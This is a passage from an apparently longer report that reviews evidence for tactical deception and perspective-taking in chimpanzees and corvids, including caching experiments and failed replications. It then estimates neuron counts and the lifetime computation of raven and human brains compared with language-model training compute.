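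The most elaborate case is Santino, a male chimpanzee at Furuvik Zoo in Sweden. Since 1997 he had collected stones in the morning and thrown them at visitors hours later. Osvath and Karvonen observed him at the start of the 2010 season. At the first visit he displayed aggressively with pieces of concrete in his hands, and the guide moved the visitors back before he could throw. This happened three times in a row. When the group returned about three hours later, Santino walked towards them calmly with two pieces of concrete in his hand. He stopped to pick an apple out of the water, took a bite, and suddenly threw once he was within range.

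The next day the guide twice moved a group back when Santino displayed. After the visitors left, he fetched a heap of hay from indoors and put it near where they stood, with projectiles underneath. He later used hay, logs and a rock to hide projectiles, and this became his preferred method. Osvath and Karvonen argue that he was preparing for a situation he had not yet experienced, because hidden stones had never fooled anyone before.

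Santino had at least learned that visitors retreat when he displays, and he could have learned a rule such as "stay calm until they are close" from a few failures. His use of hay is harder to explain this way, because he first used it when no visitors were there to react. But he is one adult male with decades of experience with zoo visitors. Once the main season began, he prepared or threw projectiles on only two of 114 days, which left little chance to check how consistent the behaviour was.

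### Size, pressure or both?

The evidence is better for social pressure than for brain size. In field anecdotes, cooperation predicted deception but neocortex size did not. In a controlled experiment on lemurs, group size rather than brain size predicted the ability to exploit a competitor's blind spot. Neither result is strong, but they come from different kinds of data.

Size probably matters as well. Brain tissue needs a lot of energy, and the adult human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest. If better wiring alone were enough for social life, natural selection should not have favored a larger neocortex in primates that live in groups with more females. The most elaborate deceptions also come from great apes, which have the largest brains of any primates except humans, though researchers hoping to find such deception have given apes plenty of attention. The six lemur species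 may have differed too little in brain size for an effect to show.

Most plausibly, a larger neocortex lets a primate learn social tricks faster and combine them more flexibly, if its social life rewards them. These data are not enough to estimate how much of the difference between a lemur and a chimpanzee is due to neocortex size. Even a precise estimate would not identify the smallest brain capable of deception, because it would describe only how often animals deceive. Overduin-de Vries and colleagues put ravens in the same top category of deceivers as chimpanzees, although a raven's brain is much smaller than a macaque's.

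## Do ravens and jays reason about what rivals have seen?

Ravens and western scrub jays guard hidden food differently when a rival might have seen where they put it, and scrub jays seem to remember which rival was watching. Stress or simple rules about a rival's eyes can't easily explain all of this. However, the experiments used few birds, and similar findings in Eurasian jays failed to replicate. Nobody has reported a bird that passes a false-belief test.

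### Hiders and thieves

Ravens and jays are corvids, members of the crow family. Most corvids cache food, hiding it for later. The same individuals sometimes steal food from places where they remember seeing other birds hide it.

Scrub jays prefer to bury food in the shade, behind barriers or far from an onlooker, according to *Corvid Re-Caching without ‘Theory of Mind’* (van der Vaart, Verbrugge and Hemelrijk, 2012). If they have to hide it in full view, they often re-cache it later, moving it to a new place when they are alone. Ravens hide food faster when rivals are around, or wait for them to leave, and then stay away from the hiding place while a rival is near. If two potential thieves are present when a raven caches food, the subordinate one raids the cache sooner when the dominant one could also see the spot and might get there first.

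This contest rewards a bird for keeping track of what others see. *Canine perspective taking*, a 2025 study of dogs, suggests that the contest has put corvids under strong selection for this ability. Caching also suits experiments because the birds do it without training and hours can pass between hiding food and moving it. The experimenter can therefore remove the onlooker before seeing what the hider does.

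### Only thieves moved their food

In *An avian perspective on simulating other minds*, Emery and Clayton (2016) revisit an experiment with western scrub jays that they published in 2001. Each jay hid wax worms in a sand-filled ice-cube tray, either while another jay watched from the next cage or with a towel blocking the view. Three hours later, out of sight of other birds, the jay got its tray back along with a new one, and could eat the worms it dug up or cache them again.

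The 21 jays formed three groups of seven, which differed in what they had done in an earlier experiment. The table gives the average share of recovered worms that they re-cached.

| Earlier experience | Another jay had watched | Hidden in private |
|---|---|---|
| Saw others hide food and stole it (tested in California) | 44% | 6% |
| The same birds, tested again in Cambridge | 28% | 8% |
| Stole food but only heard others hide it | 44% | 9% |
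| Saw others hide food but never stole it | 10% | 6% |

Jays that had stolen food before re-cached far more worms if another bird had watched them cache, and they put most of the re-cached worms in new places. Among jays that had never stolen, being watched made no significant difference to re-caching.

In a further test, the experienced thieves hid worms in one tray in front of another jay and in a second tray in private, one straight after the other. When they later got both trays back together, they re-cached 45% of the worms they recovered from the tray they had been seen using and 4% of those from the private tray. This difference shows that being watched had not just made them more nervous for the rest of the day.

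Emery and Clayton call this experience projection, meaning that a jay that has stolen food uses that experience to anticipate that an onlooker may steal too. *Dimensions of corvid consciousness*, a 2025 review, accepts this interpretation and concludes that a jay must have stolen food itself to recognize another bird as a potential thief.

The evidence for it is weaker than the slogan suggests. The statistical tests compared watched and private trials within each group but did not compare the groups with each other. The gap between 44% and 10% is large, but each figure comes from seven birds. The groups also reflect what the birds did in one earlier experiment, not their lifetime experience.

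The jays that stole without having seen the food hidden are the most puzzling, as Emery and Clayton acknowledge. They had no chance in that earlier experiment to learn that watching helps a thief. They may have worked it out, or stealing may simply have made them warier of neighbours.

### Remembering who was watching

*Food-Caching Western Scrub-Jays Keep Track of Who Was Watching When* (Dally, Emery and Clayton, 2006) tested whether scrub jays remember which bird saw what, or treat all rivals alike once they know they were watched. *Thinking of Oneself as Someone* (2026) describes the design. A jay hid food in one tray while a first observer watched, and later in another tray while a second observer watched. When the jay recovered its food, one of the observers was present again. If the first observer was present, the jay often moved the food from the first tray, sometimes back and forth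 several times, and left the other tray alone.

These repeated moves may make it harder for a watching thief to tell where the food ended up. Milius (2006), reporting on the study for Science News, calls them elaborate ruses. Leaving the other tray alone also makes sense, because digging there would show the observer food it didn't know about.

The same team found that jays take account of a rival's rank. Nine jays could cache food in either of two trays. When another jay watched, they put only about a quarter of the food in the tray nearer to it. Later, in private, they re-cached the largest share if the onlooker had been dominant. This matches the risk of theft. According to Science News Explores' *jay watch*, high-ranking scrub jays often steal from lower-ranking ones, but low-ranking jays never steal from their superiors.

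A jay in the two-observer experiment had to remember which bird had been present with which tray. It could do this without thinking about what the other bird knew, by following a rule such as "move food from the tray that was out when this bird was here". MBScience's *Memory for what, where, when and who in nonhuman animals* reports that the researchers said their result does not require a humanlike theory of mind. But a jay that uses this rule still keeps track of which rival is informed about which food, much as the chimpanzees distinguished a dominant that had watched from one that had not.

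### The peephole experiment

In all these studies, the hider had at some point seen the onlooker and could remember which way it was looking. Bugnyar, Reber and Buckner (2016), in *Ravens attribute visual access to unseen competitors*, wanted to test ravens without giving them any gaze to see or remember. They used two adjoining rooms separated by a wooden wall with two windows. Each window had a cover with a peephole two centimetres wide. A raven got food in one room under three conditions:

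- Observed. The window covers were open, and the raven could see other ravens next door.
- Not observed. The covers and peepholes were closed, and the raven could only hear the others.
- Peephole. The covers were closed but one peephole was open. The next room was empty, and a hidden loudspeaker played raven sounds recorded in the second condition.

Before the peephole trials, experimenters trained ten ravens to use a peephole. A person in the next room called the bird by name and held up a piece of cheese. While the raven looked through the hole, the person buried the cheese in the sand, then opened the door so the raven could look for it. To pass, a raven had to find the cheese within 30 seconds twice in a row on two consecutive days. Nine passed in two or three sessions. The tenth seemed afraid of the peepholes and took no further part.

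Each of the nine ravens then had two peephole trials and eight trials under the other two conditions. With a peephole open, they finished hiding food sooner than in the condition without observers (P = 0.012) and returned less often to improve their caches (P = 0.024). Neither measure differed significantly from when other ravens could see them, although the difference in speed came close to significance (P = 0.08).

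Gaze cannot explain this, because there was no other raven in the next room. The birds also could not have remembered another raven looking through a peephole, because they had only used the hole themselves and had never seen another raven do so. The design is a version of Heyes's goggles test, as is the ape experiment with a cloth barrier.

Emery and Clayton consider the experiment a significant step forward but point out several problems. The researchers chose their two measures after seeing the data, and more obvious kinds of protection did not differ between conditions. The peepholes were low, so a raven might have been able to see that nobody was there. The ravens might also have become more careful because they heard odd sounds from a bird they could not see.

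Bugnyar and colleagues can partly answer the first point, because earlier studies had found that ravens hide food faster and stay away from their caches when rivals are around. On the odd sounds, they reply that the ravens were not generally cautious. The birds cached as usual and returned to look at their food about as often in every condition, and only held back from touching it. Touching would matter if someone were watching, because ravens find hidden food by noticing where others touch, not where they look.

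This makes general alarm less likely but doesn't rule it out. The loudspeaker always played with a peephole open, so the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of the open peephole from the effect of the recording. Playing the same sounds with both peepholes closed would have separated them.

The ravens also failed to take advantage of the peephole's limited view. An observer at one hole could see only part of the room, so a raven could have hidden its food in the rest. On average the ravens made 2.8 caches out of view and 1.8 in view, a difference that could easily be due to chance (P = 0.30). Abdai and Miklósi (2022), in *After 150 years of watching*, question the use of representing another bird's view without being able to tell what that bird can see. They also suggest that ravens might not need this ability, because a raven's eyes cover about 300 degrees, so in ordinary life a rival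 sees nearly everything around it whichever way it faces.

A sceptic could propose that ravens follow the rule "be discreet if you can hear a raven and there is an open gap that you have looked through". But a raven would have to form this rule from its own use of the gap, without anyone rewarding it for guarding food there. The remaining disagreement is about whether to call such a rule an understanding of seeing.

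### A raven that misled a rival

Guarding a cache keeps information from a rival, but one raven seems to have actively misled his rival. In 2004 Thomas Bugnyar and Kurt Kotrschal described four ravens that competed to find food in clusters of closed boxes marked with different colours. A subordinate male found most of the food, but a dominant male kept driving him away from the boxes he had opened. When his losses were high, the subordinate started going to clusters with no food and opening boxes there. The dominant male often followed, which gave the subordinate a head start on the boxes that did contain food.

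This fits the definition of tactical deception, because a raven that opens a box is normally looking for food there. The subordinate could have learned the trick by chance, if he once searched an empty cluster and his rival followed. The dominant eventually learned not to follow and began searching on his own. The birds were clearly responding to each other, but one pair is not enough to tell whether either thought about what the other believed.

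### Could stress explain re-caching?

A computer model built by van der Vaart and colleagues in 2012 is the most detailed explanation of jays' food-hiding that doesn't rely on theory of mind. The simulated birds have only one learned social rule, a preference for hiding food far from other birds. The rest of their behaviour results from stress and faulty memory, and they keep no record of whether another bird watched or which one it was.

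The simulated bird remembers each place where it has hidden food or looked for it. A memory is stronger if the event was recent or happened often, and some random noise affects each choice. The model produces re-caching as follows:

1. An onlooker makes the bird uneasy, and unease makes it cache more. It sometimes digs up a worm it has just buried and puts it somewhere else.
2. The bird now has memories of hiding food in more places than there are worms.
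3. Hours later, alone, it searches some of the empty places and finds nothing. These failures are stressful as well.
4. When it does find a worm, it decides whether to re-cache it by comparing its memories of failure and success in that tray.

For the last step, let *U* be the combined strength of its memories of unsuccessful searches in the tray, and *R* that of its successful ones. The bird re-caches the worm if

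*U* / (*U* + *R*) > 0.6

For example, if the failures add up to 3 and the successes to 1, the ratio is 0.75 and the bird moves the worm. If both add up to 1, the ratio is 0.5 and the bird leaves the worm where it is.

Van der Vaart and colleagues simulated the 2001 experiment and the one on rank, using as many virtual birds as real ones in the originals. The virtual jays re-cached more after an onlooker had been present, and more from the watched tray when they got both trays back. They also re-cached more after a dominant onlooker than a subordinate one. They took proportionally more from the tray nearer the onlooker. They had hidden fewer worms there, so they searched it in vain more often.

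The model did not predict all of this from scratch, because the researchers had set its values so that virtual birds behaved like real ones, and had assumed that dominant onlookers cause more stress. But the results depended only slightly on the exact values, and one learned rule was enough for both experiments, whereas sceptics usually need a new rule for each.

Two of the jay findings need extra assumptions. To explain why only thieves re-cached, van der Vaart and colleagues suggest that jays normally do not mind a neighbour who cannot reach their food, and that only birds that have stolen know that trays can move between cages. To explain how jays keep track of who watched, they suggest that seeing the same onlooker again revives the stress a jay felt while hiding that food.

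The model also predicts that anything stressful should make a jay cache more, even if no other bird is involved. Thom and Clayton (2013) tested this with eight jays in *Re-caching by Western Scrub-Jays (Aphelocoma californica) Cannot Be Attributed to Stress*. Each jay hid an average of about 14 peanuts in a tray, and the experimenters removed them all. The jay then got 40 new peanuts, along with either the robbed tray or one in which it had never been able to hide anything. Jays that found their food gone should have cached more, but they did not (P = 0.73). They had noticed the loss, because they put a smaller share of the new peanuts into the robbed tray.

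Their other experiment is even harder to explain with the model. The same eight jays hid marked peanut halves in a single tray, some while another jay watched and some in private. Later, when alone, they moved a larger proportion of the halves the other jay had seen them hide than of those hidden in private. In the model, failed searches raise the stress associated with a whole tray, so stress would not lead a jay to move one half rather than another in the same tray.

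Thom and Clayton concede that they counted how many items the jays hid, but not how often the jays moved each one during the first session. They therefore could not check whether onlookers cause the extra early re-caching that the model depends on. With eight birds, they could also have missed a modest effect of theft.

Van der Vaart and colleagues do not seem to have published a direct reply. They could repair the model by having the bird remember how stressed it was at each hiding place. But a jay that remembers being stressed only where it hid food in front of a rival, and later moves exactly that food, in effect has a record of what the rival saw.

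Bugnyar and colleagues also object that the model predicts that birds will cache more and return to their caches more when a rival watches, whereas ravens did not. This shows that the model does not apply to ravens, but it was meant for scrub jays, and van der Vaart and colleagues had noted that several other corvids cache less when others watch.

### Failed replications in Eurasian jays

Eurasian jays gave similar results at first. In *Eurasian jays (Garrulus glandarius) conceal caches from onlookers* (Legg and Clayton, 2014), jays could hide food in a tray behind a clear screen or in one behind an opaque screen. They hid a larger proportion behind the opaque screen when another bird was next door than when they were alone. In *Current desires of conspecific observers affect cache-protection strategies* (Ostojić, Legg and colleagues, 2017), an onlooker first ate its fill of one food. Jays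 then preferred to hide that food, which the onlooker would be less keen to steal.

Amodio, Farrar and colleagues (2021), in *Little evidence that Eurasian jays protect their caches by responding to cues*, tested whether jays can combine information about what an onlooker wants and what it can see. If they can, a jay should hide more of its food out of view when the onlooker still wants that food. In the first experiment, the seven jays put a median of 17% of their caches out of view when the onlooker still wanted the food and 50% when it did not. This difference was in the opposite direction to the prediction, but it was not significant.

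After a second experiment also found no significant effect, the researchers tried to replicate the original findings. When they repeated Legg and Clayton's experiment with the same screen and design, jays hid a median of 50% of their food out of view with an onlooker present and 44% without one, which was not a significant difference. The effect of what the onlooker had eaten did not replicate either. Across all five experiments, four of the seven effects went in the opposite direction to the one predicted, and the other three were small and not significant.

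The failed replications came from the laboratory that had reported the original effects, with many of the same birds and experimenters, so they are hard to attribute to a difference between laboratories. Nicola Clayton was an author of both the old studies and the new one. Amodio and colleagues think the original studies probably overestimated the effects, as small studies tend to do if journals mainly publish positive results.

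They also offer explanations that are consistent with the jays having the ability. Each experiment's analysis included only about seven birds, too few to detect a modest effect. The jays were about five years older than in the original studies. They had also taken part in many caching experiments in which nobody stole their food, so they may have learned that they didn't need to protect it in the laboratory. If so, the tests measured the jays' motivation to protect food rather than their understanding of what rivals had seen.

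Other findings in Eurasian jays have held up better or remain untested. When a female has just eaten her fill of one food, her mate tends to share a different one with her, and the same males have done this in several studies. In *Caching at a distance* (2016), jays hid food farther away when another bird watched, but did not move away when eating powdered food that they could not cache, so they were not just avoiding company. However, keeping a distance is also the behaviour that is easiest to explain by a simple learned rule.

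Amodio and colleagues say that their results cannot settle what other corvids do. But the studies of scrub jays and ravens had equally small samples, so some of those effects are probably exaggerated too. An independent repeat on Eurasian jays is unlikely soon, since no other laboratory kept them in 2021. Research on young birds could help by showing what experience comes before cache protection. *Development of cognition in corvids*, a 2026 review, says it is still difficult to tell whether young corvids protect their food because this has worked before or because they understand that others have a different view.

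### Young ravens and adult apes on the same tests

Pika, Sima and colleagues (2020, *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*) compared ravens with chimpanzees and orangutans more broadly. They adapted a set of primate tests so that birds could answer with their beaks, and tested eight hand-raised ravens at four, eight, twelve and sixteen months of age. Seven finished. The nine physical tasks covered quantities, cause and effect, and where hidden food had gone. The six social tasks covered communication, learning from a demonstration, and theory of mind.

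The ravens already performed at their full level at four months old. Pika and colleagues describe the birds' results as very similar to those of adult apes in the tasks on social skills, quantities and causes, but do not say the same of the spatial tasks.

This does not show that ravens match apes in theory of mind as usually defined. The theory-of-mind part had only two tasks, following a person's gaze and recognising what a person was trying to do. Neither tests whether an animal understands what others know or falsely believe, and Pika and colleagues warn that following gaze is not the same as theory of mind. Two monkey species had also scored about as well as the apes on the same set of tests, so the set may be poor at distinguishing between species.

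Another limit is that the eight ravens were four pairs of siblings, raised by the people who tested them. The ravens also took the same tests four times, which gave them practice, but practice cannot explain their scores at four months, when they were first tested. The study is better evidence that a small brain can quickly acquire a wide range of skills than that it can represent other minds.

### Seeing, knowing and believing in corvids

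Ravens and scrub jays probably keep track of what rivals can see. The best evidence is the peephole experiment for ravens and the experiment with watched and unwatched peanuts for scrub jays. Either result alone would be weak, but they come from different teams and species, and the simplest rules do not explain both. The evidence is still weaker than it is for apes and macaques.

Scrub jays may also distinguish rivals that know about particular food from rivals that do not, since they seem to remember which bird watched them use which tray. The evidence comes mainly from one laboratory. Making this distinction would not require jays to understand ignorance. If Martin and Santos's account of primates also applies to jays, a jay could move the food just to end a rival's awareness of it.

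Re-caching can leave a rival with a false belief, because the rival may still think the food is in its old place. But a jay that only wants its food to be somewhere nobody has seen will also re-cache. To pass a false-belief test, the jay would have to predict that the rival will go to the old place, and act on that prediction. Bugnyar and colleagues note that in 2016 even most researchers who credit animals with some theory of mind saw little evidence that any animal attributes false beliefs. The ape experiments have since provided some evidence that apes do, but there is still no comparable result for a bird.

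Corvids are therefore relevant to the question of minimum scale because their concealment depends on what particular rivals can see or have seen, even hours earlier. In behaviour, this counts as strategic deception whether the bird uses a concept of seeing or a flexible set of rules. However, almost all of the evidence comes from hiding food, and corvids may have evolved a specialised ability for that task which they cannot use for much else.

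## How much computation do these brains represent?

A raven's brain weighs about a hundredth as much as a human brain but has about a fortieth as many neurons. Plausible estimates of the computing power needed to match a human brain differ by a factor of 10,000. Even at the high end, running a brain like a raven's would take only modest computing power. The computation needed to produce such a brain is much harder to estimate, because it depends mostly on how one accounts for evolution.

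### Counting neurons

Most modern counts come from the isotropic fractionator, a method that Suzana Herculano-Houzel and Roberto Lent published in 2005. *Systematic, balancing gradients in neuron density and number across the primate isocortex* outlines how it works on samples of cortex. The steps are roughly these:

1. Researchers cut the brain into parts and grind each part into a uniform mixture. This breaks the cells open but leaves their nuclei whole.
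2. They suspend the nuclei in a known volume of liquid and shake it, so that every drop contains about the same number.
3. They stain the nuclei and count those in a small sample, under a microscope or with an automatic counter.
4. They use a second stain, which attaches to a protein in the nuclei of neurons, to find out what share of the cells are neurons.

Each cell has one nucleus, so the total number of cells can be found by multiplying up from the sample. Suppose one ten-millionth of the liquid contains 200 nuclei, and 60% of them take up the second stain. That part of the brain then had 2 billion cells, of which 1.2 billion were neurons. A raven's pallium has about that many neurons. The pallium is the upper part of the forebrain, which includes the cortex in mammals and does comparable work in birds.

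The method agrees well with others. In *Three counting methods agree on cell and neuron number*, it gave 658 million neurons for a chimpanzee's primary visual cortex, while a count from thin slices of tissue gave 695 million. A bigger problem is that researchers have counted very few brains. *Brain size and neuron numbers drive differences in yawn duration* (Massen, Hartlieb and colleagues, 2021) added ten bird species to the published counts, but used only two to four birds of each.

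Human counts are not much better. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, found only two studies of the whole brain, with nine brains between them. The familiar figure of 86 billion neurons is the average for four men. The standard deviation was 8.1 billion, so the 95% margin of error for the average is

3.182 × 8.1 / √4 ≈ 13 billion

where 3.182 is the standard multiplier for a sample of four. The true average for men could therefore be anywhere from about 73 to 99 billion. The other study, of five elderly women, gave an average of 67 billion, with a margin from about 61 to 73 billion. The women's brains were lighter on average, but among the five women a lighter brain did not mean fewer neurons, and Goriely sees no clear explanation for the gap between the studies.

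### Why grams mislead

The table combines neuron counts for birds that Seweryn Olkowicz and colleagues published in 2016 with counts for primates. Their study did not include western scrub jays, so the table uses the Eurasian jay, a larger relative, instead. Brain masses are approximate.

| | Brain mass | Neurons in the whole brain | Neurons in the pallium or cortex | Neurons per gram of brain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
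| Eurasian jay | 4 g | 1.1 billion | 0.53 billion | 270 million |
| Raven | 14 g | 2.2 billion | 1.2 billion | 155 million |
| Rhesus macaque | 87 g | 6.4 billion | 1.7 billion | 73 million |
| Chimpanzee | 380 g | 28 billion | 7.4 billion | 74 million |
| Human | 1,509 g | 86 billion | 16 billion | 57 million |

The chimpanzee's total is an extrapolation from other primates, and its cortical figure comes from a different counting method.

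A macaque's brain weighs about six times as much as a raven's but has only three times as many neurons, and only 1.4 times as many in the pallium. Chappell (2016) reports in *Bird brains* that songbirds and parrots have about twice as many neurons as primates with brains of similar size. She suggests flight is the reason, since a flying animal benefits from a light brain with small, densely packed neurons.

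*The evolution of brain neuron numbers in amniotes* (Kverková, Marhounová and colleagues, 2022) gives neuron counts for 251 species of reptiles, birds and mammals. In its analysis, a single relationship between brain mass and neuron number fits monkeys and apes as well as the group of birds that includes crows, parrots and owls. Neuron density generally falls as brains get larger, so part of the raven's advantage in neurons per gram comes from having a small brain.

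Mass is a poor guide to neuron count among mammals too. A rhesus macaque has about 1.7 billion neurons in 70 grams of cortex, and a giraffe has about as many in 390 grams (Kazu, Maldonado and colleagues, 2014, *Cellular scaling rules for the brain of Artiodactyla*). Outside mammals, Kverková and colleagues note that the goldcrest, a 4.5-gram bird, has twice as many brain neurons as a 90-kilogram Nile crocodile.

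Totals for the whole brain can mislead as well, because birds and mammals distribute their neurons differently. Gutiérrez-Ibáñez, Iwaniuk and Wylie (2018) point out in *Parrots have evolved a primate-like telencephalic-midbrain-cerebellar circuit* that the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps control movement, contains up to 80% of the brain's cells in primates but 40% or less of its neurons in parrots. A raven has more than half of its neurons in the pallium, while a human has about a fifth in the cortex. So although a raven has a fortieth of a human's neurons overall, it has about a fourteenth as many in its pallium as a human has in the cortex. The second fraction is rough because estimates for the human cortex vary. *The uniqueness of the human brain* cites three studies that put the average at 10, 16.5 and 21 billion neurons.

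Caspar, Gutiérrez-Ibáñez and colleagues (2025) warn in *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues* that neuron counts are noisy predictors of intelligence, especially between distantly related animals. This does not affect the argument from existence, which requires only one species with the ability.

### From spikes to operations per second

Neurons communicate through spikes, which are brief electrical pulses. When a spike reaches a synapse, it can release chemicals that raise or lower the voltage of the next neuron. If the voltage gets high enough, that neuron fires its own spike. A simple computer model represents the strength of each synapse by one number, the synaptic weight. Whenever a spike arrives, the model adds the weight to a running total for the receiving neuron, which takes about one arithmetic operation.

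Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, used this kind of model to estimate how fast a computer would have to be. He is a philosopher who consulted more than 30 experts for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. His main method amounts to

operations per second ≈ synapses × spikes per second × operations per spike at each synapse

A human brain has roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and an average neuron fires somewhere between once every ten seconds and once a second. Spikes therefore reach synapses 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ times a second. A very simple model needs one operation for each arrival, and a more detailed one might need 100, which gives a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second.

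Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations per second would be enough to match a human brain, and gives less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ would be necessary. One of his reasons for doubting much higher numbers is the energy needed to erase information. Erasing one bit at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, and a brain uses about 20 joules a second, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. If every operation erases at least one bit, the brain cannot perform more operations than that. He considers this argument persuasive but not conclusive.

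These figures are estimates of how much computation would be enough with the right software, which may be very hard to create. The brain itself may use less computation than this, or work in a way that has no close counterpart in arithmetic. It also signals in ways that the simple model leaves out, such as through chemicals that diffuse among many neurons at once. Carlsmith acknowledges that the experts he spoke to may have been more sympathetic to low estimates than neuroscientists in general.

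The roundworm *C. elegans* shows how little such models may capture. It has only 302 neurons, and researchers have had a map of their connections since 1986. Yet by 2020 nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the real worm in a wide range of situations.

### A synapse is not a parameter

This conversion is needed because equal numbers of synapses and language model parameters do not mean equal computation or equal ability. A human neuron has about 1,700 synapses on average. If a raven's neurons have as many, its brain contains nearly 4 trillion synapses, more than most language models have parameters.

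A synapse operates only when a spike arrives, perhaps once a second or less. In a standard network, each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition for every token. A network with 4 trillion parameters that processed 1,000 tokens a second would perform about 8 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. A raven's brain with 4 trillion synapses, each receiving one spike a second and performing one operation per spike, would perform 4 × 10¹² operations a second.

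A language model's parameters usually stay fixed after training, while the strength of a synapse keeps changing with recent activity. Some of these changes fade quickly, so synapses can help store both short-term and long-term memories. A language model stores information about the current text mainly in temporary values that are not counted as parameters.

A brain grows new synapses and loses old ones, so it learns partly by changing which neurons connect, whereas a parameter has a fixed place in its network. This could make a synapse worth more than one parameter. But synapses are unreliable, and a spike often has no effect when it reaches one, so a brain may need many synapses to do what a network does with one precise number. Nobody can therefore say whether a raven's 4 trillion synapses are equivalent to more or fewer than 4 trillion parameters.

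### A four-year-old child and a four-month-old raven

A brain's lifetime computation is the number of operations it performs each second multiplied by the number of seconds it has been alive. This is an animal's closest equivalent to training compute, because an animal learns while it uses its brain and has no separate training period.

Four years last about 1.26 × 10⁸ seconds. At 10¹⁵ operations per second, a child's brain will have performed

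10¹⁵ × 1.26 × 10⁸ ≈ 1.3 × 10²³ operations

by its fourth birthday. With a fortieth of the neurons, a raven would perform about 2.5 × 10¹³ operations per second. Four months last about 1.05 × 10⁷ seconds, so its total at that age is

2.5 × 10¹³ × 1.05 × 10⁷ ≈ 2.6 × 10²⁰ operations

This is about twice the compute needed to train a language model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens. Carlsmith's range moves both totals a long way:

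| Operations per second in a human brain | Child at four years | Raven at four months |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 1.3 × 10²¹ | 2.6 × 10¹⁸ |
| 10¹⁵ | 1.3 × 10²³ | 2.6 × 10²⁰ |
| 10¹⁷ | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 2.6 × 10²² |

The raven's rate is a fixed share of the human rate, so the child's total is nearly 500 times the raven's in every row, and this ratio is more certain than either total.

The human rate is for an adult, but using it for a four-year-old probably introduces little error. The child's brain is somewhat smaller, but may be more active for its size. *Approximate Invariance of Metabolic Energy per Synapse during Development in Mammalian Brains* reports that synapses in two areas of the human cortex can use two or three times as much energy from about age three and a half to the early teens as at other ages. The calculation also includes sleep. Counting only the child's roughly 16,000 waking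 hours lowers the total to about 6 × 10²².

Scaling by neurons assumes that a raven's neuron does as much computation as a human one. Among mammals, energy use gives some support for treating neurons as equal. *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron* (Herculano-Houzel, 2011) found that glucose use per neuron varies by only 40% across six species of rodents and primates, including humans. But *Recent developments in parrot cognition* (Rössler and Auersperg, 2022) reports that pigeon neurons use only a third as much glucose as those of mammals. If computation is proportional to energy use and ravens resemble pigeons, the raven's total drops to about 9 × 10¹⁹. Bird neurons may instead do the same computation with less energy, in which case no correction is necessary.

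Other reasonable choices raise the total. Scaling by pallial neurons gives about 8 × 10²⁰. Rough estimates give mice about 14,000 synapses per neuron, eight times the human figure. If ravens had as many, their total would be about 2 × 10²¹. These corrections are small compared with the factor of 10,000 in the table.

The raven's age is the least certain input. It is the youngest age at which Pika and colleagues tested their ravens, and they did not test whether the ravens could track what a rival knows about hidden food. If ravens can't do that until they are three years old, their lifetime computation by then is about 2.4 × 10²¹ operations, nine times the estimate for the younger age.

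The child and the raven have also learned different things, since no bird has passed a false-belief test. So the two totals don't show that a raven acquires the same ability with 1/500 of the computation.

### What evolution spent

Neither total includes anything that happened before birth or hatching, which could be a very large omission. Carlsmith's example is an image classifier that takes about 10¹⁰ operations to label a picture but took about 10¹⁹ to train. If evolution trained the raven's brain, counting only the bird's own life may be a little like counting the operations used to label pictures and leaving out those used in training.

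In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, then Carlsmith's colleague at Open Philanthropy, estimated the total computation performed by all animals' nervous systems since neurons first evolved, as part of a forecast of when AI might transform the world. Most of these animals were tiny, with nervous systems like a roundworm's, but they were so numerous that together they performed something like 10²⁵ operations per second. Neurons evolved roughly 10¹⁶ seconds ago, so the total comes to about 10⁴¹ operations, nearly a billion billion times the child's lifetime total.

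Her estimate was for the evolution of humans, but it applies about equally well to ravens. The ancestors of birds and mammals separated only about 300 million years ago, so the two groups share most of this history.

The figure could be too high or too low as an estimate of the computation needed to repeat evolution. It includes every animal, although most left no descendants with large brains. Natural selection is also inefficient, because what happens in an animal's life affects selection only through how well the animal's genes spread. A more efficient search might find the same brain with far less computation. But the estimate leaves out the computation a programmer would need to simulate the world in which the animals lived and competed.

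### The genome bottleneck

Evolution can pass on its results only through genes, which carry little information compared with a brain. Anthony Zador made this argument in *A critique of pure learning* (2019), and called the limit a "genomic bottleneck". The human genome has about 3 billion letters. There are four possible letters, so each one carries two bits:

3 × 10⁹ letters × 2 bits = 6 × 10⁹ bits, or 0.75 gigabytes

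To list the brain's connections, one would have to name the neuron at the other end of each synapse. Picking one neuron out of 10¹¹ takes about 37 yes-or-no choices, because 2³⁷ is a little over 10¹¹. With 10¹⁴ synapses, the list would need

10¹⁴ synapses × 37 bits ≈ 4 × 10¹⁵ bits

This is about 600,000 times as much as the genome can hold, and the genome also has to encode the rest of the body. A bird's genome is even shorter, at roughly 1.2 billion letters, or 0.3 gigabytes. A language model with 1 billion parameters usually takes up 2 gigabytes.

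The genome must therefore contain rules for growing a brain, such as which types of neuron should connect, rather than a finished wiring diagram. It cannot contain much of what an individual learns, such as a jay's memory of which rival watched it hide food or a child's vocabulary.

Sceptics of the 10⁴¹ figure can reply that however much computation evolution used, each newborn animal inherits less than a gigabyte of the results. On this view, the lifetime total is a better guide to how much computation learning requires, because nearly all of the detail in an adult brain has to come from growth and experience.

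Zador, however, argued that most animal behaviour depends more on innate wiring than on clever learning, since a spider can hunt from birth and a foal can walk within hours. An animal can inherit a great deal of useful structure from a small genome, because a short set of rules can generate that structure, just as a short computer program can draw an elaborate pattern.

### Expensive training or a good learning rule?

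One way to interpret the computation that evolution used is as training. A newly hatched raven would then be like a network that has already finished most of its training, and the computation its brain performs over its lifetime would greatly understate the computation required.

The other treats evolution as a search for a good way to learn. The search produced a basic layout for the brain, a set of drives and rules for changing synapses, which together let an animal learn quickly from its own life. It may have taken an enormous amount of computation, but nobody has to repeat it for each new brain. Engineers also need a good learning rule, but they can look for one in small experiments and then use it in every later model. The computation needed for each new model is then closer to a lifetime total.

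The size of the genome is not enough to determine which view is right, because short messages can be very hard to find. A 128-bit encryption key fits in 16 bytes, but guessing it could take more than 10³⁸ attempts. Similarly, the bottleneck limits how much information evolution can pass on, but not how much search it took to find that information.

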